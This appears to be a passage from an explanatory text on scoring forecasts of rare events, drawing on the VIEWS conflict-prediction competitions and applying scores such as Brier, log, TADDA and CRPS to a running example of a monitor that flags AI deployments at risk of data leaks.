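Average precision rises a lot when a system sorts likely relapses better and only a little when it finds onsets that nobody expected, while AUROC does the reverse. A team that can make five inspections a week could not follow up the amber warnings, about 18 a week, so average precision suits it better. AUROC may suit a team that can check every amber case automatically. McDermott and colleagues similarly recommend AUROC when missed events have very serious consequences, and AUPRC when false alarms have serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern.

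McDermott and colleagues dismiss the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high, because developers comparing models need a measure that rises with the right improvements, whatever its level. That is a fair reply for developers, but someone deciding whether to buy a warning system needs to know how many of its alarms will be false. The precision-recall curve shows this at each threshold, as McDermott and colleagues accept, but the area under the curve does not. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer, also warns that neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve by itself shows the workload that false alarms create.

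The belief that AUPRC is simply better for rare events is widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still repeats the claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

### The log score

The *log score* is another proper scoring rule for probabilities. It equals −log of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better, and its penalty has no upper limit. If an event occurs, the two scores compare as follows (using natural logarithms):

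| Forecast probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%. Suppose a system reports 0.01% for every quiet deployment in the running example, where the true chance is 1%. Its Brier score on the at-risk set is only 1% worse than if it had reported 1%, but its log score is about 65% worse. Anyone who relies on small probabilities of serious harm should want a score that clearly penalizes a hundredfold error.

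Finding onsets also improves the log score more than the Brier score. Over all cases, the calibrated monitor improves on the fixed transition rates by 19% on the log score and 7% on the Brier score. Which improvement to the monitor is better depends on the score used. On the at-risk set, calibrated amber warnings improve the Brier score by 1% and the log score by 13%, whereas sorting the original flags improves them by 9% and 6%. The amber level mostly changes small probabilities, from 0.4% to about 3% for some deployments and 0.1% for others, and the log score is sensitive to such changes.

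*Calibration in Context* (2026) shows that every proper score can be split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, so an evaluator can also check whether a poor log score comes from miscalibrated probabilities or from failing to tell cases apart.

The drawback of the log score is that a single event can decide the whole comparison. Yes-or-no persistence gives 0% to all 95 onsets, so its log score is infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the minimum then largely determines the result. Persistence scores 0.097 if they replace 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, 0.13 with a minimum of 0.1%, and 0.26 with a minimum of one in a million. Evaluators should therefore fix the minimum before they see any outcomes and publish it with the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration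 and the log score, since each measures something different.

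## How a conflict forecasting competition's score rewarded predicting no change

In 2020 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to compete at forecasting changes in violence, because conflict models often missed sudden rises and falls in deaths. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) describe the results in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*. The team added a new score meant to reward forecasters for getting the direction of change right, but a forecast of no change beat almost every entry on it.

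### The task and the judges

Fifteen teams sent in 17 sets of forecasts by the deadline of September 30, 2020. Nine sets covered African countries, and eight covered the continent in map squares of the size that HydraNet uses. For each country or square, a team had to forecast a single number, the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths in fighting that involved a government:

*y* = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last known month + 1)

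The last known month came two to seven months before the target month. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700, about 1. Adding 1 lets the formula handle months without deaths, so a rise from 0 deaths to 1 counts as 0.69. A rise from 0 deaths to 10 (2.4) counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 100 (2.2), so the formula does not distinguish onsets from escalations, which is a drawback for early warning.

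The teams forecast two periods. One was October 2020 to March 2021, which they forecast in advance with data up to August 2020. The other was a test on the 36 months from 2017 to 2019, in which each forecast could use only data from at least two months earlier. The teams could not tune their models to months that had not happened yet, but six months provide little evidence. In February 2021, sudden changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique dominated the country-level scores.

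A committee of two political scientists and a former German foreign ministry official, all independent of the organisers and the teams, judged the entries. The invitation had named mean squared error as the main measure, and many teams fitted their models to it.

### A penalty for the wrong direction

Squared error doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the direction of change right. If the actual log-change is 0.3, forecasts of −0.1 and 0.7 both miss by 0.4 and get the same score, although an aid agency that relied on the first would have prepared for violence to decrease. The organisers' new score, *targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation* (TADDA), adds a penalty for forecasts in the wrong direction.

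Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, later analysed the score. (Johannes Bracher also led the comparison of COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland.) For a forecast *ŷ* and an outcome *y*, they define it as

TADDA(*ŷ*, *y*) = |*ŷ* − *y*| + *a*(*ŷ*, *y*)

where the penalty *a* depends on a tolerance ε:

| Forecast and outcome | Penalty *a* |
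|---|---|
| *ŷ* > ε and *y* < −ε | *ŷ* − ε |
| *ŷ* < −ε and *y* > ε | −*ŷ* − ε |
| Anything else | 0 |

Lower scores are better. The organisers set ε to 0.048, which corresponds to a change of about 5% in deaths.

Suppose a team forecasts a rise of 0.5 and deaths fall by 0.3. The distance is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.452, for a total of 1.252. A forecast of no change would have scored 0.3, and such a forecast never incurs the penalty, even if a war breaks out, because zero lies inside the tolerance. TADDA therefore adds a penalty for predicting the wrong change but none for failing to predict a change.

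No entry beat the no-change forecast on TADDA for countries in either period. For squares, none beat it in the 2017–2019 test, though two did at some lead times in the real future. The committee concluded in its report, which Bracher and colleagues quote, that "the TADDA score appears to overly favor the simple no-change model". It based its accuracy award on squared error alone.

### The best single number to report

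Bracher and colleagues explain this result by working out what a forecaster should report if they have a probability for every possible outcome but can submit only one number. The *optimal point forecast* is the number with the best expected score, so it depends on the scoring rule.

The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean, by the same algebra that makes the Brier score proper. The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median. Raising a forecast *x* slightly increases the absolute error if the outcome is below *x* and decreases it if the outcome is above, so the expected error is lowest when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side.

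Under TADDA, raising a forecast that is already above ε has an extra cost. If deaths fall by more than the tolerance, both the distance and the penalty grow. Let π₋ be the probability of such a fall and *F*(*x*) the probability that the outcome is at most *x*. The costs and gains cancel when

*F*(*x*) + π₋ = 1 − *F*(*x*), or *F*(*x*) = (1 − π₋)/2

With a 20% chance of a fall, for example, the forecaster should report the 40th percentile instead of the median.

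A forecast above ε has a better expected score than ε itself only if the probability of a rise beyond the tolerance is greater than (1 + π₋)/2, where π₋ is the probability of a fall beyond it. If the probability of such a rise is above 50% but not above that threshold, the best forecast is exactly ε. If neither a rise nor a fall beyond the tolerance has a probability above 50%, the best forecast is the median, which then lies inside the tolerance. The same rules apply in reverse to falls.

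For example, suppose the log-change will be either 0.5 or −0.5, and the chance of a rise is 60%. Because 60% is below the 70% threshold, the best forecast under TADDA is 0.048, a 5% increase in deaths, even though the most likely outcome is a 65% increase. The expected score is 0.490 for a forecast of 0.048, 0.500 for no change, and 0.581 for a forecast of 0.5.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lopsided distribution that has a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. The chance of a rise beyond the tolerance is 62%. The chance of a fall beyond it works out at about 20%, which puts the threshold at 60%, so the forecaster is only just confident enough to go above ε. These are the expected scores:

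| Number reported | Squared error | Absolute error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| Median, 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| TADDA optimum, 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Zero | 0.088 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

A forecaster who knew the true distribution and reported its mean would score 0.219 on TADDA, worse than the no-change forecast's 0.216. Most teams had aimed for the mean because they fitted their models by minimizing squared error. Reporting the median would have beaten the no-change forecast here, but only because a rise was more likely than not.

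When most units stay as they are, even absolute error favors forecasting no change. Suppose the company in the running example scored log-changes and every active week had exactly one incident. A quiet deployment flagged by the monitor has a 22% chance of an onset, so its median change is zero. A forecast of zero has an expected TADDA score of 0.15. Forecasting the mean change, which is also about 0.15, gives a worse score of 0.24. Zero is also the best forecast for an active deployment, which has only a 19% chance of going quiet. Someone with all the monitor's information would therefore do best on TADDA by submitting the persistence forecast for all 10,000 deployment-weeks. Squared error would at least reward that information, because on the flagged weeks the mean scores 0.082 and zero scores 0.106.

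### Fitting forecasts to TADDA

Bracher and colleagues then tested their explanation on the competition's forecasts for countries in 2017–2019. They built a simple model that gave each country an equal chance of returning to each of its last nine known monthly death counts. From the resulting distribution they took two forecasts, the mean for squared error and the optimal point forecast for TADDA. For Mali in February 2019, for example, the mean was −0.39, a fall of about a third, and the TADDA optimum was zero, or no change.

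The table compares these forecasts with no change and with a weighted average of the teams' entries, averaged over the six lead times:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| Weighted average of the entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine-month model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month model, TADDA optimum | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The weighted average of the entries beat the no-change forecast by 30% on squared error but did 3% worse on TADDA. The forecasts fitted to TADDA beat the no-change forecast by 3% on that score. They led at every horizon, though their lead shrank to 0.001 at seven months.

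A team that submitted the forecasts fitted to TADDA, the measure designed for change, would have come first on it. Those forecasts did well largely because they resembled the no-change forecast. Of the fitted forecasts, 78.8% predicted exactly no change, whereas nothing changed in 72% of the observed cases. The log-change was at least 0.69, equivalent to going from no deaths to one, in about a tenth of the cases, but the fitted forecasts predicted a rise of any size in no more than a tenth.

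The no-change forecast could be beaten on TADDA, as the committee had suggested. When Bracher and colleagues used three to seven months of data instead of nine, even the means did slightly better than no change. They used nine months for illustration, although five had worked best on earlier data.

The simple model also did surprisingly well on squared error. For forecasts two months ahead, its mean had an error of 0.487, compared with 0.504 for the weighted average of the entries. It stayed ahead up to four months out and fell behind from five months on. The comparison slightly favored the entries, because the organisers had set the weights using results from the same three years. Predicting no change was therefore a weak benchmark for squared error, and a 30% improvement on it is less impressive than it sounds.

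### The entries' record on other measures

Later accounts of the competition differ on how well the models did. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War* that models could learn to predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. But Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that the no-change forecast had beaten most of the models on common measures.

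The later statement is too strong for countries. The organisers' own benchmark, a machine-learning model with more than 400 inputs, had a squared error of 0.747 in 2017–2019, lower than the no-change forecast's 0.800. Almost all the entries beat this benchmark on most measures, so most of the country entries probably beat the no-change forecast on squared error. Their weighted average did so at every lead time.

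The statement is closer to the truth for squares. About 99% of square-months have no deaths, and the organisers found that forecasting zero everywhere beat many models on squared error. *Predicting (de-)Escalation of Sub-National Violence Using Gradient Boosting* (Vestby, Brandsch and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the losing entries, from a team that had itself suggested no change as a benchmark. Of the models the team tried, its preferred one was best at predicting changes where changes happened, but it also raised more false alarms. The best entries for squares did beat no change on squared error.

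The organisers also scored rises, falls and near-zero changes separately. On the rises and falls, almost every entry did better than the organisers' benchmark. These scores help show where a model goes wrong, but ranking models by them would reward exaggerated forecasts, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Most country models missed an outbreak that an early warning system ought to catch, the violence in Tanzania in October 2020, when fighting spread across the border from Mozambique.

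### Averaging the entries

The organisers computed a weighted average of the entries, giving more weight to those with lower squared error in 2017–2019. In forecasts of the real future, the weighted average did better than the average entry but worse than the best one, for both countries and squares.

The first part of that finding was almost guaranteed. If several forecasts *f* have the average *f̄*, then

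(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*f* − *y*)² − average of (*f* − *f̄*)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the squared errors. Suppose two teams forecast 0 and 1 and the outcome is 0.2. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34, while the average forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.09. The organisers' unequal weights complicate the algebra a little, but a combined forecast that beats the average entry is still weak evidence that the teams had complementary knowledge.

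A better argument for averaging is that nobody knows in advance which entry will be best. Felix Ettensperger's combination of machine-learning models had the lowest squared error for countries in the real future, 0.656, ahead of Mueller and Rauh's entry, which used newspaper topics, at 0.732. For 2017–2019, Mueller and Rauh's entry had been ahead of Ettensperger's. Averaging has a drawback for early warning, though, because if only one model predicts an outbreak, it has little influence on the result.

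The organisers tried to give entries credit for unusual information by removing each one in turn from an equally weighted average and measuring how much the squared error rose. For five of the nine country entries, removal did not increase the error of forecasts seven months ahead.

### Choosing and announcing a score

The organisers told the teams about TADDA in the invitation, but they asked for one number per case and named squared error as the main measure. No single number is generally best for both measures. Bracher and colleagues argue that organisers should either announce one score for forecasters to aim at or say which summary of the probabilities, such as the mean, they want. If they request a specific summary, they can use several scores, as long as that summary is the optimal forecast for all of them.

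Organisers also need to specify the details of the score. In *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022), the team of Attinà, Carammia and Iacus calculated TADDA with tolerances based on the spread of observed changes instead of the fixed 0.048. A wider tolerance penalises fewer forecasts for predicting the wrong direction, so scores calculated with different tolerances are not comparable.

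Competitors can still have an incentive to misreport their beliefs when organisers announce the right score. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOMAC* that weaker competitors often win by chance when organisers rank them by total score, and that a winner-take-all prize gives competitors a reason to misreport. A team that expects to finish second might have a better chance of winning if it overstates the probability of an unlikely outbreak.

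The organisers introduced a second version of TADDA during the evaluation and later thought it would have suited the competition better. It would still have encouraged caution. The penalty for a no-change forecast when deaths rise or fall is only 0.048, while forecasting a 0.5 rise when deaths don't change incurs a penalty of 0.452. Under the formulas that Bracher and colleagues derive, a forecaster should predict a rise beyond the tolerance only when more than two-thirds sure of one.

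Squaring both the absolute distance and the penalty works better. In the lopsided example, the optimal forecast would then be about 0.147, much closer to the mean of 0.167. The organisers report that a few entries would have beaten the no-change forecast on a squared version of the score. Forecasters would still have a reason to report something other than the mean, though a weaker one.

Vestby and colleagues suggested the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which measures how closely forecasts and outcomes agree:

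CCC = 2 cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / [var(*ŷ*) + var(*y*) + (mean of *ŷ* − mean of *y*)²]

A perfect forecast scores 1. A no-change forecast scores 0, because a constant forecast has no covariance with the outcomes. But the coefficient can reward exaggeration. Suppose a team's honest forecasts explain a quarter of the variance in the outcomes, and forecasts and outcomes both average zero. The coefficient is 2 × 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.40. If the team doubles every forecast, the coefficient rises to 0.50, although the squared error rises to that of a no-change forecast. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi also object that the coefficient can penalise a more accurate model because its forecasts vary less.

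Bracher and colleagues think it may be possible to design a score that rewards the correct direction and still has the mean or median as its optimal forecast. They also propose a simpler method that scores the size of the change with squared or absolute error and uses the Brier score for a separate forecast of the probability of an increase. The committee likewise recommended separate measures for direction and size. In the running example, a forecaster could then report the 22% chance of an onset in a flagged deployment, which TADDA gives them an incentive to round down to zero.

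Their most general proposal is to collect the whole probability distribution, so that forecasters don't have to choose a single number to summarize it. The VIEWS team asked for such forecasts in its next challenge, in 2023–24.

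## Scoring whole probability distributions against stronger benchmarks

A single-number forecast cannot show a small chance of very many deaths. Suppose one country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and otherwise none, and another has a 60% chance of two deaths and otherwise none. The mean is 1.2 deaths in both, so a team that can submit only the mean must give them the same forecast, although only the first may be close to war. Hegre and colleagues use a similar pair to explain why the VIEWS team asked for whole probability distributions in its 2023–24 challenge. They argue that single-number forecasts are least informative in places with little previous violence, where early warning matters most, because the forecasts there cluster around zero.

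### The 2023–24 challenge

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts of monthly deaths in fighting that involved a government. Some covered countries worldwide, and others covered map squares in Africa and the Middle East. In June 2024, the teams submitted their final forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Since one year provides little evidence, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

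Each team described its distribution with up to 1,000 samples, each a possible number of deaths. With 1,000 samples, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none becomes ten samples of 120 and 990 zeros. A team could also send a single number, which the organisers turned into samples from a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Hegre and colleagues warned in a preprint that this probably understates the uncertainty.

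This time the organisers scored the raw number of deaths instead of its logarithm. They thought adding one death to every count before taking logarithms was arbitrary, and they hoped raw counts would reward forecasters who were willing to predict more than zero deaths. But with raw counts, a few wars dominate the averages. For a forecast of zero deaths everywhere, nine of the ten largest errors between 2018 and 2023 came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. Forecasting zero everywhere was still hard to beat, because 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months had no deaths.

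### Three scores for a distribution

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, in this case every number of deaths. If every sample is the same number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. Lower is better for all three scores.

The second score looks only at the probability given to roughly what happened. It sorts death counts into 11 bins, which start with 0, 1–2 and 3–5 and end with everything above 1,000. If *n* of the 1,000 samples fall in the same bin as the outcome, the *binned log score* is

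−log₂[(*n* + 1)/1,011]

The organisers add one imaginary sample to each bin as a floor, which prevents infinite penalties.

The third, the *interval score*, uses the range from *L* to *U* that leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the forecast probability. The score is the width of the range, *U* − *L*, plus 20 times the distance from the range to the outcome if the outcome falls outside it.

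In the country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths, an all-zero forecast has a CRPS of 0 if nobody dies and 120 if 120 people die, so its expected score is 0.01 × 120 = 1.200. For every threshold below 120 deaths, the correct distribution gives a 99% probability that the toll won't exceed it. It scores 120 × 0.01² = 0.012 if nobody dies and 120 × 0.99² = 117.612 if 120 people die, so its expected score is 1.188. Forecasting the exact risk therefore improves the expected score by only 1% over ignoring the risk entirely.

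The table adds two forecasters who overstate the risk:

| Forecast chance of 120 deaths | CRPS | Log score, no floor | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.200 | infinite | 0.114 | 24 |
| 1% (correct) | 1.188 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 24 |
| 2% | 1.200 | 0.085 | 0.099 | 24 |
| 4% | 1.296 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 24 |

For an event of size *D* with true probability *p* and forecast probability *q*, the expected CRPS is *D*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]. The correct forecast improves on the all-zero forecast's expected score by a fraction *p*, however large *D* is. A forecaster who doubles the true risk gets the same expected score as one who forecasts zero, and anyone who overstates it further does worse. When the risk is 1%, few forecasters could be sure of staying below 2%, so forecasting zero is the safe choice.

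A log score with no floor gives the all-zero forecast an infinite expected penalty. With the floor, the penalty for a miss is about 10, and the correct forecast beats the all-zero one by 18%.

The interval score is the same for all four forecasts. Each puts the chance of any deaths below 5%, so every range runs from 0 to 0. The organisers considered a wider range but found that 1,000 samples are too few to estimate more extreme percentiles reliably.

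The floor also encourages forecasters to understate rare risks and leave out the rarest, even under the binned log score, which is the most favorable to warnings of rare events. Under that score, a forecaster who believes in a 1% risk does best by submitting nine samples of 120 instead of ten, and one who believes in a 0.1% risk does best by submitting none.

### Warnings of rare, large AI incidents

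Suppose every onset in the running example leaks 120 records. The 95 onsets then leak 11,400 records, which is also the total CRPS of an all-zero forecast over the 9,500 quiet weeks. Giving every quiet deployment its correct average risk of 1% lowers the total to 11,286, an improvement of only 1%. The calibrated monitor lowers it to 9,864, an improvement of 13%. Most of the monitor's benefit therefore comes from identifying which deployments are in danger, not from getting the average risk right.

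The difficulty grows as incidents get rarer. If a deployment has a 0.01% chance of leaking a million records, forecasting that risk exactly improves the expected CRPS by only 0.01% over always forecasting zero, which no realistic test could detect. Test periods without incidents are also common, and they favor the all-zero forecaster. Over 100 independent cases with a 1% risk each, there is a 37% chance of no incidents.

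Evaluators of AI warning systems who care about such incidents should probably report a log score over severity bands alongside the CRPS. Samples are a poor format for this score because it takes at least 10,000 of them to represent a probability of 0.01%, the median that the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard gave for an AI-caused catastrophe within a year. Asking forecasters directly for the probability of each band would be simpler.

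### Conflictology and the other benchmarks

The organisers started with a few simple benchmarks. One forecasts zero everywhere. Another takes the last known number of deaths and spreads it a little with a Poisson distribution. A third samples at random from 20 years of global records, so it gives every country almost the same forecast.

They later added *conflictology* on the advice of the committee that would judge the entries. The name is modeled on weather forecasters' climatology. Conflictology takes the death counts from a place's last 12 known months and treats each as equally likely in every future month. If a country had 11 months without deaths and one month with 50, it forecasts a 1 in 12 chance of 50 deaths and an 11 in 12 chance of none for each future month.

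These are the benchmarks' average scores for countries in 2018–2023:

| Benchmark | CRPS | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Last value | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
| Random draws from world history | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |

The last-value forecast has a terrible average because of 2023. Its CRPS that year was 679, although countries averaged only 54 deaths a month, so nearly all the error came from predicted deaths that never happened. The forecast had repeated the October 2022 figures for every month of 2023. Ethiopia was probably the main cause, since a truce in November 2022 ended its war in Tigray. Over the other five years, last value averaged 54.0 and all zeros 57.5, so last value would beat all zeros if 2023 were left out. Conflictology is less exposed to this problem because one terrible month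 makes up only a twelfth of its forecast.

For map squares, conflictology scored slightly worse than all zeros on the CRPS, at 0.51 against 0.45. Adding the past 12 months of data from the eight neighboring squares lowered its score to 0.45 as well.

Conflictology forecasts much better than "no change", but it still predicts the status quo. It assigns zero probability to violence in a country that has had 12 peaceful months, or to a monthly death toll higher than any in the past year. One team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a refined version of it from the start, choosing how many past months to use for each country. The preprint describes their entry as "by definition unable to predict any changes in trends". The organisers did not hold the other teams to the conflictology benchmark because it had not been announced when the challenge opened.

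A benchmark based on the recent past would not always be stronger than persistence for AI incidents. In the running example, it could use the share of a deployment's past 12 weeks that had an incident as its forecast probability. For forecasts one week ahead, its Brier score would be 0.041, more than twice persistence's 0.019, because last week's state is much more informative than the state 12 weeks ago. It would narrowly beat persistence only for forecasts four or more weeks ahead, where a flat 5% for every deployment would beat both. It would also give zero probability to about 85 of the 95 onsets, since most quiet deployments have been quiet for all 12 weeks. The challenge's forecasts ran from three to 14 months past the last data, and an average of the recent past does well at that sort of range.

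### The rankings

PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that helps run VIEWS, reported that conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares in February 2025. The closest entries for countries were a model by Randahl and Vegelius, which sorts countries into conflict states and estimates how they move between those states, and a regression model by Patrick Brandt. The closest entries for squares were the "Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees" models from a research center at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich.

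More than halfway through the forecast period, a benchmark made of 12 past values was ahead of every team's model, even though the field included neural networks and models that used large collections of news. The CRPS is a proper score, so the teams had no reason to shift their forecasts towards zero, as they did under TADDA in the earlier competition. But it averages over every country and month, and the past year was a good guide in most of those, so using a proper score did not make the competition more of a test of predicting change.

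Hegre and colleagues planned to publish the final evaluation in a second article in the autumn of 2025. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, records that the challenge ended with a closing event in 2025 and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the results. Its publication list includes the article that set out the challenge but no final evaluation. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, report that their models ranked first among all contributions for squares in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the July 2024 to June 2025 forecasts. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so the ranking doesn't show whether their models overtook it.

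### Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees

Mittermaier and colleagues combine two models. The first, built from many decision trees, estimates the chance of any deaths in a square that month. The second, trained only on square-months with deaths, estimates how many there will be if there are any. If the first model gives a 3% chance of deaths, 30 of the 1,000 samples come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros. They trained separate models for each of the 12 forecast distances.

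One version of the system learned from the whole area, a second combined models for six regions, and a third picked the better parts of each. The table compares the first version with the best of the five benchmarks in each year:

| Year | Forest model, CRPS | Best benchmark, CRPS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 4.1% |
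| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 3.9% |

In 2018 and 2023, the strongest benchmark was the one that draws from 20 years of history, which is almost all zeros for squares. In the other years, it was conflictology with neighbors. The forest model beat the strongest benchmark every year, but only barely in 2021 and 2022, when a few squares had enormous death tolls that no forecast came close to. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's CRPS and total deaths was 0.99998. A yearly CRPS therefore depends far more on how deadly the year was than on the forecaster's skill, so comparisons are mostly useful only within the same year.

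The margin on the binned log score looks much larger in Mittermaier and colleagues' results, with 0.07 for the forest model in 2018 and 0.86 for conflictology. Most of that gap seems to come from the floor, which adds one imaginary sample to each of the 11 bins. Conflictology has only 12 samples for each square, so if all 12 are zeros, the floor cuts the probability of no deaths from 100% to 13/23, or 57%. Hegre and colleagues expanded every forecast to 1,000 samples before scoring it and got 0.08 for conflictology, which is still slightly worse than the forest model.

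#### Is a gain of 0.007 worth anything?

Mittermaier and colleagues beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007 when they took the best of their three versions each year. They worried that such a small difference might be irrelevant or due to chance, so they ran a simulation to assess its value.

They created artificial years with as many squares as the real ones, 157,320 square-months each, of which between about 1,280 and 1,680 had deaths. They started with nearly perfect forecasts, then made them worse by swapping some of the forecasts for violent square-months with all-zero forecasts from elsewhere. This kept the total predicted violence the same but put more of it in the wrong place. Each additional 10% of misplaced forecasts raised the CRPS by 0.018 in the artificial 2018 and 0.027 in the artificial 2023.

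At that rate, an improvement of 0.007 corresponds to putting about 3 or 4 more of every 100 violent square-months in the right place, or roughly 50 more a year. The number would be higher for real forecasts, because they also get the number of deaths wrong, and those errors weaken the effect of misplacement on the score. In data with so many zeros, a difference in the third decimal place can reflect a useful improvement in the forecasts.

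The simulation puts a value on the gain, but it doesn't support Mittermaier and colleagues' further conclusion that the gain is real and not random variation. Whether chance produced it depends on how much the scores would vary with different wars. The better evidence is that the forest model, which they tuned on data from before the first of the six years, beat the best benchmark in all six. If the two were equally good and the years independent, that would happen one time in 64.

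To find the source of the improvement, Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the forest model and the five benchmarks within each country. Over all countries, the model came fifth of six on the CRPS. About half the countries had no deaths in a typical year. In those countries, the benchmarks usually tied for first by forecasting only zeros, while the model came last because it always assigns a small probability to violence. When they kept only the countries and years with some violence, the model came first.

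The second ranking selects cases by their outcome, so it favors models that predict more violence everywhere (the forecaster's dilemma). The first ranking is no fairer, because it counts a loss of a thousandth of a point in a peaceful country as heavily as a large win in a violent one. The CRPS over every square avoids both faults, and the forest model wins on that score, so its gain cannot come only from predicting more violence.

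Even so, the model gives limited early warning. Mittermaier and colleagues found that it predicts where people will die better than when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its samples were zeros before a significant number of deaths.

### Scoring active and quiet places separately

Schincariol scored forecasts both square by square and within active zones, meaning those with deaths in the past year. Only 0.2% of the observations had any deaths, so an average over all squares mostly measures how close to zero a model's forecasts stay in peaceful ones. Within an active zone, the score can show whether a model can predict how the fighting will move. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, the VIEWS forecast resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's map. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, while Schincariol's model did so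 in eight. The actual number of such squares was seven.

Scores for active zones leave out new outbreaks, so quiet squares need their own score. If a square counts as quiet after 12 months without deaths, conflictology gives it the same forecast as all zeros. A model can beat that forecast only by using information other than the square's own recent violence, such as news reports or fighting in neighboring squares.

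A team can use one model to forecast a whole distribution of outcomes and calculate from it the probability of reaching a threshold. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) do this for deaths, with thresholds of 25 for a country and one for a square. An evaluator could use the CRPS for the number of deaths in active zones, and the Brier and log scores for the probability of at least one death in quiet squares.

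The same division would suit AI incidents. For deployments that already have leaks, the useful forecast is how many records leaks will expose next week, and recent weeks' totals are a hard benchmark to beat. For quiet deployments, the useful forecast is the probability of any leak. The forest models always give quiet squares some chance of violence, but Mittermaier and colleagues' published scores do not show whether that chance was higher in the quiet squares where violence then broke out.

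## Setting warning thresholds by the costs of misses and false alarms

A company cannot tell from any of the scores so far whether the monitor in the running example is worth having. Suppose that each flag leads an engineer to read a deployment's logs for ten minutes. Four false alarms a week then waste less than an hour, which is well worth it to catch 57 incidents early. If each flag means shutting down a customer's deployment for the week, the same four false alarms may do more harm than the incidents would have done. The monitor's recall, precision and Brier score are identical in both cases. To judge which system is better, evaluators need to know how people will respond to its warnings, how burdensome that response is, and how much harm an unexpected incident does.

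### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have a simple model of this decision that dates from the early 20th century. As Richardson describes it in *Predictability and economic value*, acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and it prevents the whole loss *L* that the event would otherwise cause.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | *C* | *C* |
| **Don't act** | *L* | 0 |

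If an event has probability *q* and would cause a loss *L*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average. Acting costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. If an incident costs a company 50 times as much as an inspection, the company should inspect any deployment with more than a 2% chance of an incident.

In the running example, never inspecting a quiet deployment costs 95*L*, because all 95 onsets do their full damage. Inspecting only the deployments that the monitor flags costs 257*C* + 38*L*. This is less than the cost of never inspecting if 257*C* is less than 57*L*, that is, if *L* is more than about 4.5 times *C*. If *L* is more than 243 times *C*, inspecting all 9,500 deployments costs less than relying on the monitor.

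Richardson measures the *value* of a forecast as a share of what perfect warnings would save, starting from the cheaper of always acting and never acting. The table gives the costs as multiples of *C*:

| Loss *L* | Never inspect | Inspect all | Inspect flagged | Perfect warnings | Monitor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*C* | 190 | 9,500 | 333 | 95 | −151% |
| 10*C* | 950 | 9,500 | 637 | 95 | 37% |
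| 50*C* | 4,750 | 9,500 | 2,157 | 95 | 56% |
| 100*C* | 9,500 | 9,500 | 4,057 | 95 | 58% |
| 200*C* | 19,000 | 9,500 | 7,857 | 95 | 17% |
| 300*C* | 28,500 | 9,500 | 11,657 | 95 | −23% |

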